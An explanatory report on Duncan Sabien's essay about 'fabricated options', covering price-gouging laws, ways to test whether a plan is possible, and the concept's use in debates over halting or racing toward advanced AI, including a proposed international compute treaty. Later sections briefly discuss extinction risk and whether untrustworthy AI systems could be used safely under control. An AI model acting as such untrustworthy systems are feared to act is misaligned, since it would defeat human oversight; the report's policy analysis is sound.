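# Duncan Sabien's "Fabricated Options" and arguments about stopping or regulating AI

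## What is a fabricated option?

A fabricated option is a choice that someone treats as available even though it cannot exist or cannot have the results they imagine. Duncan Sabien, a teacher and writer, introduced the term in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* (2021), an essay on LessWrong, a group blog and forum about reasoning and AI. He criticizes people for comparing a real choice that has drawbacks with an alternative that looks possible only because they have skipped the details, and then thinking less of the real choice because it is worse. The essay doesn't discuss AI, but people often raise the same objection in arguments about AI, usually without using Sabien's term. Someone proposes that the world not build the most dangerous systems, or that governments regulate them, and someone else replies that nobody has that choice.

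Sabien wrote the *Participant handbook* (2021) of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking and decision-making. He has also worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He helped promote MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its blog, and he endorses the book's position as his own in forum comments. He therefore takes a side in the AI dispute, though the essay does not depend on his position. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists the essay under 17 October 2021 with 302 points and 132 comments, which include some of the best objections to it.

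Sabien begins with gyroscopes. A spinning gyroscope resists tilting, and its axis swings slowly sideways when one would expect it to fall. Sabien can imagine a world just like this one except that gyroscopes do nothing odd, and that world seems plausible to him. A physicist would know that it couldn't exist, because the odd behaviour follows from the same laws that govern every other moving object, and removing it would mean changing those laws.

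His other introductory example is XYZ, a liquid from William Poundstone's book *Labyrinths of Reason*. XYZ fills the oceans of a "Twin Earth" and behaves just like water, but it is a different chemical. Most people will accept this until a chemist asks whether XYZ has a density of 997 kilograms per cubic metre, freezes at 0°C, boils at 100°C, can make up about 70% of a human body, and dissolves exactly what water dissolves. Each yes rules out more candidates, and there are only so many ways to arrange protons, neutrons and electrons in a molecule that small. When readers questioned him, Sabien allowed one exception, water made of antimatter. He thought heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, was nowhere near similar enough.

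Sabien uses both cases to make a point about how error feels: "Until we actually zero in on the incoherence, the imagined thing feels coherent." If he is right, being able to picture an option clearly is no evidence that anyone could choose it.

Logan Strohl, Sabien's partner, tested this idea in *Investigating Fabrication* (2021). Strohl bought a gyroscope, played with it, and then carefully tried to imagine one that was not weird. The result was a blurry round image with the label "spinning disk" attached, plus some remembered sensations of weight and pressure. Strohl concluded that imagination relies on a person's existing expectations, so it cannot by itself expose any that are wrong. Handling a real gyroscope can, because it may not behave as the person expects.

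### From a $100 roll to no roll

Sabien's main example is price gouging. After a disaster, prices of basic goods can shoot up; he mentions toilet paper at $100 a roll and a ten-mile Uber ride at $500. Onlookers are appalled, and lawmakers propose to ban or cap the increases, hoping that people will keep delivering and selling goods at ordinary prices.

Sabien answers that getting goods to people in a flood or a riot is harder and more dangerous, so the lowest price sellers will accept goes up. Suppose a driver would bring toilet paper into a flooded town for at least $60 a roll. A law that caps the price at $2 doesn't make the trip any easier or safer, so the driver stays home or sells on the black market, and the shop has no toilet paper.

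Sabien sets this out as two menus, one that the lawmakers have in mind and one that they actually face:

| Action | What lawmakers imagine | What they face |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Bad people go on charging outrageous prices for essential goods | People can get essential goods, but with more difficulty and at higher cost |
| Forbid sharp price rises | The bad people stop, and essential goods sell at reasonable prices | People cannot get the goods at all |

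Both menus contain the same actions. The law is the obvious choice on the imagined menu, but Sabien says doing nothing is "(usually)" better on the real one. He offers no data for this. He treats it as introductory economics that many of his readers already accept, and asks them to apply the intuition to other cases.

Parenting is one of Sabien's examples. A parent who forbids a friendship or forces a child to keep up the piano tends to imagine getting the good result with no downside, but often loses the child's trust. Sabien grants that the result is sometimes worth that loss, but he objects to ignoring the loss when weighing the options.

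Sabien finds the same habit in arguments about online block lists, where some people want a community in which nobody blocks anyone and everyone can follow every discussion. He thinks a rule against blocking would leave some members exposed to people who had abused them and drive others out of the conversation, though he admits he may be caricaturing the other side. On abortion, he borrows a question from John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules*, "an orphan, or an abortion?", because he thinks the phrase "a living baby" hides what the child's life might be like. The last example, headed "2020", is blank in the essay, but Sabien filled it in with the pandemic in the comments. He wrote that one American camp imagined a few weeks of lockdown while a competent government prepared its response, and the other imagined a small number of inevitable deaths while life went on much as before.

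### Two forms

Sabien describes two forms of fabricated option but does not name them. This report calls one an invented outcome, where the action is possible but could not have the results imagined for it. The price cap is an example, since any legislature can pass one. The other is an invented action, which nobody can take.

The fabricated option in the essay's saddest example comes closest to being an invented action. "Taylor" has spent years trying to help a partner, "Kelly", who has severe mental health problems, but Taylor's efforts, therapy, medication and money have not been enough. Taylor sees a choice between saving Kelly and watching Kelly drown. Sabien thinks Taylor can no longer save Kelly, and can only let Kelly find a way to swim alone or keep trying and drown too.

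Both forms do harm by making a real option look bad in comparison. When the outcome is invented, option A is a real action with an imaginary good result, and option B is a real action with visible drawbacks. People choose A because it looks better, and they get A's actual results. When the action is invented, A is impossible, B is the best option available, and C is a worse outcome that happens by default. People reject B because it is so much worse than A, and since A can't happen, they end up with C, which for Taylor is going under.

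The two forms can overlap. Taylor can keep helping but can't achieve the rescue, so the case could also count as an invented outcome. Sabien thinks the distinction matters little and mostly ignores it. It matters more when checking a claim, because an invented outcome is a mistake about consequences, while an invented action is a mistake about what people can do.

The lawmakers and parents in Sabien's examples fool themselves, but one reader mistakenly took "fabricated" to mean deliberate deception. Another reader described a fabricated option as the complement of a false dichotomy, because it adds an unrealistic option where a false dichotomy leaves out a realistic one.

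### Why people would do this

Sabien explains that people fabricate options because they flinch from uncomfortable choices. Someone about to be forced into such a choice feels "surely not" and turns to any alternative they can find, which is usually a pleasant fiction. His examples all begin with "if only they would just", followed by "calm down", "listen", "forgive me" or "hang on a little longer".

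Strohl's notes describe an example from a few days before a planned chest operation. Strohl kept considering cancelling the surgery, but then nothing would change. Going ahead meant pain and recovery, so Strohl would reject that too and return to cancelling. After a few rounds, Strohl would imagine pushing a button and having the result without the operation. Strohl describes this step as stitching together the good parts of two options and dropping the bad parts of both, and says that it brought a burst of relief and an odd absence of resistance.

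On another day, Strohl was overwhelmed by noise in San Francisco on the way to a doctor. Strohl began to decide to "just be fine" but noticed the thought before finishing it. Acting fine was possible but would lead to exhaustion later, and Strohl chose to do it knowing that.

This account is vivid, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one person, close to Sabien, who had just read the essay and spent a week or two looking for the thing it describes. Strohl also finished without knowing what purpose the self-deception served. Flinching may not be the only cause of fabricated options. John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, suggested in the comments that they arise naturally when people set some constraints aside while searching for a solution.

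### The quarrel over price caps

Several readers thought Sabien had picked a bad example. One compared price caps to the withdrawal limits banks use to stop a run. In a panic, the reader argued, there may be enough toilet paper for everyone who buys at the normal rate, and the shortage comes from people who stock up for a year or buy to resell. If nobody is allowed to resell at a high price, those people have no reason to hoard.

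In the thread that followed, a commenter called Daniel V answered that high prices also stop hoarding, because marginal buyers leave the last pack on the shelf, and that they draw in supplies from places that need them less. He said a price cap may discourage resellers but gives ordinary shoppers a reason to arrive early and stock up. Another commenter, Jiro, replied that shops which cannot raise prices often limit how much each customer may buy. Daniel V conceded that this was a good point but doubted that the effect was large. He called it an empirical question, and nobody in the exchange had the data to settle it.

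Jiro's point partly undermines Sabien's second menu, the one he calls real. If a cap leads shops to ration, the result is neither normal supply nor bare shelves, and the menu omits it. Other readers noted that some sellers charge far more than their costs require because buyers have nowhere else to go. A cap on such increases need not drive the seller away. The driver in the flooded town stays at home because $2 is less than the trip costs, but a driver whose trip cost $1 would still come.

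A commenter named Shmi disputed Sabien's assumption that people support these laws because of what they expect the laws to achieve. Shmi said that most people do not think that way, and that "price gouging is unfair" is enough to pass a bill, whatever happens afterwards. Another reader added that lawmakers gain from responding to public outrage and are not punished for consequences that voters never trace back to them.

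Sabien called this an excellent point. He replied that proposals should be judged by their consequences whether or not the people making them think that way, and that people who want to be effective often should. He was not assuming that others were trying to reason about consequences and failing. This reply defends his method, but it weakens the essay's claim that the lawmakers' thinking is confused. If voters wanted to punish greed and lawmakers wanted votes, perhaps nobody ever pictured full shelves at normal prices. In that case the law could still be bad, but no one would have fabricated an option.

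Sabien had already acknowledged in the essay that some versions of anti-gouging laws do "marginal good". He was describing the typical proposal and setting aside an "unusually competent minority". He also cautioned readers against giving up whenever a problem has no perfect solution. He says there are often third paths, but people have to see the constraints before they can find a way round them.

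Later work on price-gouging laws, which doesn't address Sabien's idea, is consistent with that hedge and perhaps with a larger one. *Price gouging* (2025), a note by economists, describes circumstances in which gouging lowers social welfare, and these broadly match some of the cases the laws are meant for. The note still supports the standard view that price controls can be harmful in most cases. Helveston (2024), in the *North Carolina Law Review*, departs much further from Sabien's view. He calls the traditional objections to these laws theoretically unsound and undermined by recent qualitative data, and argues that reformed laws could protect consumers with few side effects.

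The price cap is a less certain case than the ones Sabien opened with. A gyroscope that behaves like a brick would break the laws of physics, while a price cap that leaves goods on the shelves would break only a generalisation about markets, and such generalisations have exceptions.

### The 2026 version

The example is missing from *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*, an abridged version of Sabien's essay published in 2026 by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. The abridged version also omits abortion, block lists and "2020", but keeps gyroscopes, water, parenting and the drowning partner. The published note says only that the text was adapted for the site's audience, so it is unclear whether the objections influenced the cuts. When a reader wished in 2021 that Sabien had avoided political examples, Sabien strongly disagreed and said that LessWrong needed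 the practice.

The 2026 version has more careful wording in some of the surviving text. Sabien now calls it "plausible", rather than "clear" as in 2021, that saving Kelly was not a real option. The Twin Earth example also changed after readers pointed out that it comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it to argue about what words mean and didn't need a perfect copy of water. Sabien now credits Putnam and requires only a liquid that ordinary observers in 1750 could not tell from water. Despite this easier standard, Sabien still uses much the same list of questions from the chemist to conclude that no such substance is possible.

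The abridgement also has no examples from public policy. Anyone who wants to apply the idea to a law or a treaty has to go back to the 2021 essay, where the main policy example is the one that readers argued over.

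## How can you tell an impossible option from a difficult one?

Sabien doesn't offer a test for this. His general advice about fabricated options is to "use your rationality", and he apologises for having no room to explain how. The comments under *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* go further, especially John Wentworth's comment about how people search for solutions.

### Starting from an impossible plan

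Wentworth imagines a planner facing a problem that is too hard to solve directly. The planner ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and then looks for a way to satisfy the ignored constraints. Until the planner finds one, the plan can't succeed as it stands, so it is a fabricated option.

An impossible plan can still be a good start. Wentworth says it often helps to pretend that anything sold at Home Depot, an American chain of hardware shops, will appear in his living room by magic. If he wants shelves, he can design them without thinking about where the wood will come from, and then easily get it by driving to the shop. He considers a fabricated option unhelpful when nobody can get it or anything like it, and no achievable plan would solve the problem in a similar way. Even the price cap could have been a useful start if lawmakers had gone on to ask how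 to keep shops stocked, for which one reader suggested stockpiles and airlifts.

The planner therefore needs to know which constraints are safe to ignore. Wentworth calls a constraint taut if it is very hard to loosen and slack if it is easy. His examples of constraints that are usually taut are coordination, interfaces (the places where separate parts have to fit together) and the ability to recognise real expertise. He doesn't argue for the list, but coordination is clearly harder to get than something like wood, which anyone with money can buy. If ten rival fishing fleets are to catch less, all ten have to decide to do it, and each has a reason to wait until it trusts the other nine. A plan that begins "if everyone agreed" skips most of the work. Taut constraints can still be loosened, though, and countries do sign fishing treaties.

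A reader of *Investigating Fabrication*, Logan Strohl's follow-up to Sabien's essay, suggested that people who believe strongly enough in an option feel as if they already have it, so they stop looking too soon. If someone then points out that they don't have it, they may feel that person is taking it away.

### Four different objections

People who dismiss an option may mean different things. Suppose a river town wants volunteers to build a concrete flood wall before the spring thaw. One critic says the concrete can't harden in the time left. Another says it can, but only if the winter is unusually mild. A third expects good weather but doubts that the volunteers will come back after the first weekend. A fourth thinks the wall will be finished on time but push the water into the village downstream.

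Only the objection about the concrete makes the plan impossible, and an engineer could check it. The chance of a mild winter could be estimated from weather records. To judge whether enough volunteers would turn up and stay, the town could look at how many people finished its earlier projects. The flooding of the village is a reason to think the plan is bad, even if the town can build the wall. If the town had forgotten the village, the harmless wall it imagined would also be an invented outcome. If it knew about the flooding and went ahead anyway, it would be choosing a real option that its neighbours have good reason to hate.

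These objections are easy to confuse because "that will never happen" can express all but the last. One of Sabien's readers thought many disagreements come from different estimates of which options exist, such as a human society on Mars or today's wealth shared equally. Another replied that some estimates are plainly false, while these two options might or might not prove possible. That reply seems right, since known chemistry rules out XYZ and nothing as definite rules out a town on Mars.

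*Beware of Fake Alternatives*, a LessWrong essay that doesn't use Sabien's term, is about options that people could take but won't. Its main example is someone who wants to get fit but decides against a gym because exercising at home would save about $50 a month. They stop the home workouts after two weeks, but still don't join the gym because they could always work out at home.

The essay's author had run a series of online talks with a friend, and the two decided to hold the next one in person, with pizza. They needed a venue and some money. The pizza event always seemed better than another Zoom call, but doing nothing always seemed better than organising it, so they held no event for almost a year.

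Nearly two years after writing the essay, the author admitted that the gym was a tricky example, since many people pay for a membership and never go. The same doubt about follow-through applies to both options. The essay suggests asking how a good friend would rate the odds, and being wary of any plan that needs more willpower than usual. One of Sabien's readers learned this from computer games. The reader had an 11 p.m. bedtime and thought one more 20-minute game at 10.45 would be harmless, but got to bed three hours later. The reader now treats "one more" as an unknown number of games and decides on that basis.

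### When a long shot is worth trying

If an option is possible but uncertain, whether to try it depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value of success, *F* the value of what people have left after a failure, and *B* the value of the best alternative. On average, trying is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so it makes sense to try when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

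If success is better than failure, *p* must therefore be above (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). Suppose *S* = 100, *F* = 20 and *B* = 40. The break-even chance is then 20/80, or 0.25. An option with a 30% chance of success is worth 44, which beats the alternative, but an option with a 5% chance is worth only 24. It would be wrong to call the 5% option fabricated, because some people who try it will succeed. The practical advice is still the same as for a fabricated option, which is to take the alternative.

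The break-even chance depends heavily on *F*. If people can try the long shot and then fall back on the alternative with little lost, *F* might be 38. The break-even chance then drops to about 3%, so the 5% option becomes worth trying. The reader of *Investigating Fabrication* described an extreme case, in which every realistic option means dying. It can then make sense to keep looking for a way out against all the evidence, because *B* is no better than *F* and any chance above zero is enough.

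Sabien's fabricated options are those where *p* is zero. Anyone who tries one gets *F* and gives up *B*, as Taylor does by going under while trying to save Kelly.

The rule gives no way to estimate *p*. Two people can agree that a plan is possible, and agree on every other number in the rule, but reach opposite decisions because one puts the plan's chances at 10% and the other at 40%. The rule also uses average outcomes, so someone who could not survive a single failure may reasonably want better odds than it requires.

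### False dichotomies and nirvana

Looking for more options can resolve a false dichotomy, while spotting a fabricated option requires checking whether the options already listed are possible. But a critic who exposes a fabricated option can easily create a false dichotomy by rejecting the attractive choice and claiming that only two grim ones remain. On price caps, one reader objected that triple prices and empty shelves were not the only possibilities. Another said that anyone who sees a person drowning should consider calling a lifeguard, meaning a professional, though Taylor had already tried therapists.

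Economists have had a similar idea for decades. Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which people compare an existing institution with an ideal one and conclude that the existing one is inefficient. He wanted people to compare real institutions with each other. His target was a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who argued that a free market would invest too little in invention and that government, or some other body not run for profit, would have to pay for research. Demsetz replied that people can't tell whether government would do better if they examine only the market. Peirce, a US financial regulator, illustrates the mistake in the speech *Alligators in Nirvana* with a story from the economist George Stigler. A judge at an opera competition hears the first singer make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without hearing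 her sing.

Demsetz called this the "grass is always greener" fallacy, and he found two more in Arrow's paper. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) discusses both. Arrow thought inventors needed contracts that would let them pass their risks to other people, and he counted the lack of such contracts against the market. Demsetz argued that if the contracts cost more to provide than they were worth, their absence would not be a waste, and calling it one would assume a free lunch.

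The other fallacy is that "people could be different". Insured people tend to take less care, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Demsetz compared this to iron ore that miners leave in the ground because it costs too much to dig up. Insurance could be complete if insured people stayed just as careful, but people would have to be different for that to happen. Wishing they were is close to Sabien's "if only they would just".

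Sabien's essay doesn't mention Demsetz, and their ideas differ slightly. A fabricated option is one that someone wrongly thinks they can choose, while an ideal may serve only as a standard for comparison. Demsetz accepted using ideals this way, to see which practical arrangement came closest.

Demsetz's argument is also easy to overuse. Conversable Economist (2021), an economics blog, points out that it doesn't show that all policies will fail. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, even calls the missing contracts a "market success". But Demsetz had only supposed that the contracts cost more than they were worth, and calling the market a success on that basis favors it without examining the alternative.

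### Checking a plan

Strohl's follow-up ends with practical advice. Its warning signs include the stitching and the burst of relief that Strohl had noticed before the operation, the word "just", and the sense that the answer is obvious and other people are making things difficult.

Strohl suggests that anyone who notices these signs imagine the option slowly and in detail, looking for blanks. If the missing details come effortlessly, Strohl counts that as evidence that the option is fabricated. If the person starts wanting to look things up, that is evidence against it. Strohl tried this on a wish to eat a chocolate chip cookie without the calories, and immediately imagined them leaking out as little golden musical notes when the cookie broke in half. None of these details depended on anything outside Strohl's head.

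The test works better on daydreams than on plans, because it measures what the person knows. Most people would find many blanks if they tried to imagine how a vaccine works, while an enthusiast can describe a perpetual motion machine in full detail. A blank is mainly a reason to find out more. Peirce retells a scene from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planning, in which a computer scientist works out the best way to deliver potatoes to Moscow. His program would work if the figures were reliable and someone could redirect the potatoes at will, but he hadn't had time to visit the cold stores or interview their managers, and the program failed.

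Sabien recommends an exercise called Murphyjitsu. According to LessWrong's *Murphyjitsu* page, the planner makes a plan, then imagines that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed. If that would be a shock, the plan is ready. Otherwise, the planner works out the most likely cause, guards against it, and repeats the exercise. The organisers of a pizza event would probably not have been shocked if a year had passed without one, and the venue and the money were the obvious things to worry about.

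Businesses use a similar exercise called the premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) has a team assume at the start of a project that it has failed and ask what went wrong. In an ordinary review, the team would ask what might go wrong. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on it thin and notes that Klein's article cites only one piece of research, from 1989.

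Neither exercise can prove that a plan is impossible, since almost any ambitious plan can fail in unsurprising ways. Trying to repair the plan is more informative. If each likely failure has a defence that someone could carry out, the plan is difficult. It may well be impossible if every defence requires another step that nobody knows how to carry out, although a better planner might still find a repair.

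### Using the term

Sabien expects people to misuse his term. He warns that people who learn new jargon tend to think they can recognise a thing when they have only learned to suspect it. He would like them to ask whether a case fits and how they would know. But he admits that expecting people to do this is also a fabricated option, because the real choice is between good terms that people misuse and no good terms. In 2021 he added that LessWrong might do better than the general public, but the 2026 version of *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* leaves this out.

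The reader who had taken "fabricated" to mean deliberate deception proposed "incoherent" instead. Another thought "imaginary" would be clearer but worried that it sounded mocking. A third suggested "comb-over", after the hairstyle that fools nobody, as a funnier name, but liked that Sabien's phrase reminds people they have other options. The hint of deceit matters more in a public dispute than in private reflection, because people told that they have fabricated something may start defending their honesty instead of their plan. It is clearer to say that the plan is impossible, unlikely, harmful or something nobody will carry out, because then they know which objection to answer.

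These questions can help with any proposal:

- Who would have to do what, and by when?
- Which constraints does the plan ignore, and what would loosen them?
- Have the same people followed through on anything similar?
- How would everyone else respond, and who would bear the cost?
- What is the chance of success, and what would be left after a failure?
- What is the best alternative that someone would really carry out?
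- What fact would change a supporter's mind, or a critic's?

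## Is "just don't build it" a fabricated option?

Three web searches found no one, including Sabien, using his term in arguments about halting AI. The searches did not cover his later posts, research papers or the news, so he may have made the connection somewhere. He presumably doesn't think a halt is a fabricated option, because he endorses MIRI's book, which calls for a halt. The people in this dispute use reasoning much like that in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*, but in their own terms.

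"Just don't build it" could be advice to one company, one country or the whole world. A company can stop, but if its staff believe this will end the danger, they have probably invented that outcome, because competitors can carry on. A halt by every country would do far more, but sceptics doubt anyone can bring it about.

### Why a halt might be unavailable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote its book, made a well-known version of the argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Yudkowsky wrote that people can't simply decide not to build it, because the chips it needs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He guessed that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able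 to. He argued that if the big developers all hold back, weaker ones will get there later, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a severe halt across the whole Earth.

Yudkowsky had already dismissed that exception in November 2021. An anonymous questioner suggested that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI was a coordination problem. He replied that he had written fiction about a world that made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but that Earth would never do that. In Wentworth's terms, he thought coordination was an extremely taut constraint.

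In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one supporter of a halt still expected governments to keep building AI, openly or in secret, after a treaty had banned private research. The commenter argued that experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and that whoever wins may control the future. Many leaders are also old enough that medicine invented by superintelligence might be their only chance of not dying soon, and the commenter thought they might accept a 20% risk of extinction to get it. Another commenter answered that most people would be horrified by even a 5% risk of destroying the world. Both are guessing about motives. If the first is right, some development would continue despite a halt, and how much that matters depends on how large a project can stay hidden.

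In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) objects mainly to the effects a pause would have. Safety researchers would have to study weaker models, and she thinks their record without good models is poor. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to examine, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She also expects a pause to push research underground or into countries with looser rules, and to make progress more sudden after the pause ends.

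In the comments, one participant predicted that a pause would never win enough international backing, so its supporters would have to give up or settle for too small a coalition. A critic asked whether the objection was that international limits were impossible or that they were undesirable. Good verification in every country would address Belrose's concern about research moving abroad, but not her concern that safety researchers need stronger models. If she is right about the researchers, even a perfectly enforced pause has a serious drawback.

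### The case for trying

In "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to the general pessimism. She complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, while taking on the problem of making superintelligence safe, which doesn't look much easier. She listed valuable technologies that people had delayed or not pursued, including human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, which US regulators kept out of human trials for decades.

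Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. If the winner's AI would kill everyone, neither side gains by winning. A commenter objected that policymakers, and the AI researchers Grace had surveyed, mostly found the risks too speculative to outweigh the benefits, and that rival countries feared each other more than she acknowledged. Another commenter thought this exaggerated how settled policymakers' opinions were. Grace's argument can convince only people who believe the danger is real, so a large part of the task is persuading others that it is.

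In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable. The title contains "just", the word Strohl treats as a warning sign, but Sharpe calls the solution "obvious (though not easy)". He proposes a pause on frontier work towards AGI, more investment in narrower tools and defensive systems, and binding global safeguards. He admits that his historical examples of restraint are imperfect and doubts that a pause on all frontier development is feasible. The examples show that countries sometimes give up a dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that many governments and investors badly want.

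Even the claim that one company's exit would achieve nothing is open to dispute. *A frontier AI company should shut down* asks whether competitors would carry on as before if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its own product might end the human race. But such a shutdown would be hard to arrange. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website for MIRI's book, predicts that if Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him.

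### What a worldwide halt would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a detailed plan. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The plan therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

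The agreement would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models on a scale that companies had already reached by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

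To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take roughly two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly complete a banned run.

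That calculation holds only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as one trained at today's limit for a ban. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or would help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

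This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and it may be the weakest, because ideas can spread in conversation and are harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an approach to AI needing far less computing power could defeat the agreement. Their plan also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before the others could stop it. The other countries would respond first with sanctions and then by disrupting the project in ways the plan doesn't specify.

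The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a track record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Meanwhile the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier overall. They also argue that racing is far more likely than a halt to lead to authoritarian rule, since a handful of people could end up controlling the most powerful technology.

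They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. They expect leaders to find that will once they understand the danger, and propose starting with smaller steps to build trust. This expectation is the part of the plan closest to Sabien's "if only they would just". The rest of the plan specifies who would do what, so critics can object to individual steps.

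### Yudkowsky's change of position

In March 2023, less than a year after "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely. He wanted them to track every AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. This is close to the exception he had allowed in 2022. He still didn't think developers could solve the problem by holding back voluntarily, but he was now asking for the enforced halt he had said Earth would never attempt.

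LessWrong commenters have since tried to explain why almost nobody in AI safety called for a pause before 2022. They suggest that people thought AGI would need too little computing power for governments to control and would arrive too suddenly for the public to react. Some also feared that publicity would attract more developers. By 2023, the best models needed thousands of specialised chips, and millions of people had used ChatGPT. But one commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had never shared those assumptions and hadn't pushed for a pause either.

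Those explanations come from other people and are about a whole community more than Yudkowsky himself. The facts had changed in ways that made a halt easier to enforce and to argue for. He also changed his strategy and began to campaign for a halt, which he had treated as hopeless. No government has agreed to one, so his earlier forecast could still prove right.

### The same charge against racing

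Supporters of a halt can accuse the racers of fabricating an option too. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, raises the question of what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If it does nothing with its lead, China catches up. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that a race can leave both countries worse off, so a country that finishes ahead of China might still have done better with another strategy.

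A common plan is to use the lead to make superintelligence safe, with early AGI doing much of the research. Scher and colleagues reply that those systems would have to be either trustworthy already or safe to use while untrustworthy. They think each is unlikely on its face, and that AI strong enough to solve the safety problem quickly may be too dangerous to build. If they are right, winning the race is possible, but the safe outcome it is supposed to bring is fabricated.

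The racers can answer that winning only has to be safer than losing. *China won't win the AI race* describes their case as an argument that racing is justified "absent coordination", but calls it sloppy and criticizes it for lacking any regret or effort to coordinate a way out. The argument depends mostly on coordination being unavailable, so if a deal has a reasonable chance, the racers have left out an option.

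niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried to put a number on that chance. The model compares ways of reaching transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world drastically. Extinction has a value of 0, and survival under a joint international project has an average value of 1. The other inputs are niplav's guesses:

| Who builds it | Chance of extinction | Value if people survive | Average value |
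|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, while the United States stays out | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Joint project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A race that either country might win averaged 0.754, and staying out averaged 0.722. niplav then supposed that the United States sought a joint project and stayed out if the attempt failed. This averaged 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. niplav concluded that the attempt is worthwhile if the chance is at least 20%, but did not test any chance between 10% and 20%. Applying the break-even rule to the model's averages gives a threshold of about 13%.

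Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the break-even chance. niplav gives the United States a one-year lead but draws the two countries' dates independently from ranges that span decades, so the averages imply that the United States wins only slightly more than half the races. niplav noticed this problem and expected it to have a slight effect, but if the United States won every race, the break-even chance would rise to about 52%.

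Other changes favour negotiation. niplav puts the risk of doom at about 55%, far above the 10% in the table. If the risk were higher in every outcome except the joint project, negotiation would need a lower chance of success to break even. A commenter also objected that a country can seek a deal and still race if its rival refuses, so a failed attempt would do little harm and even a small chance of success could justify trying. niplav found this interesting and suggested a new model in which either side might also join the project and secretly cheat.

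The model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but not for determining whether 13% or 52% is nearer the truth. Its joint project would still build transformative AI, about 20 years later than the United States would in a race, so the model doesn't cover a permanent halt.

### Shutdown or controlled takeoff?

Some people who want international limits prefer a controlled takeoff to a complete shutdown. They would let a few projects build more capable AI slowly, under close supervision, and use it for safety research. In the 2025 LessWrong exchange, a writer called Raemon argued that a shutdown is simpler. Both plans begin with countries agreeing to put their AI chips where other countries can inspect them. Raemon saw no reason to think the few remaining steps to a shutdown would be especially hard once countries had done that.

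A supporter of a controlled-takeoff proposal called Plan A agreed that politics was not the main difference. A shutdown might even be more popular with people who dislike technology, because Plan A would automate much of the economy. The supporter mainly worried that an agreement might not last 30 years, since such agreements often broke down in war games the supporter had run. They therefore wanted to use AI that people could still control to do as much safety research as possible while the agreement lasted. Raemon's side doubted that AI able to do the hardest research would be safe to use.

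Raemon also pointed out that MIRI eventually wants superintelligence, after far more preparation. If the body running a shutdown later approved careful development, the result would look much like a controlled takeoff. So the two sides mostly disagree about what to do once countries control the chips, and how long that control would last.

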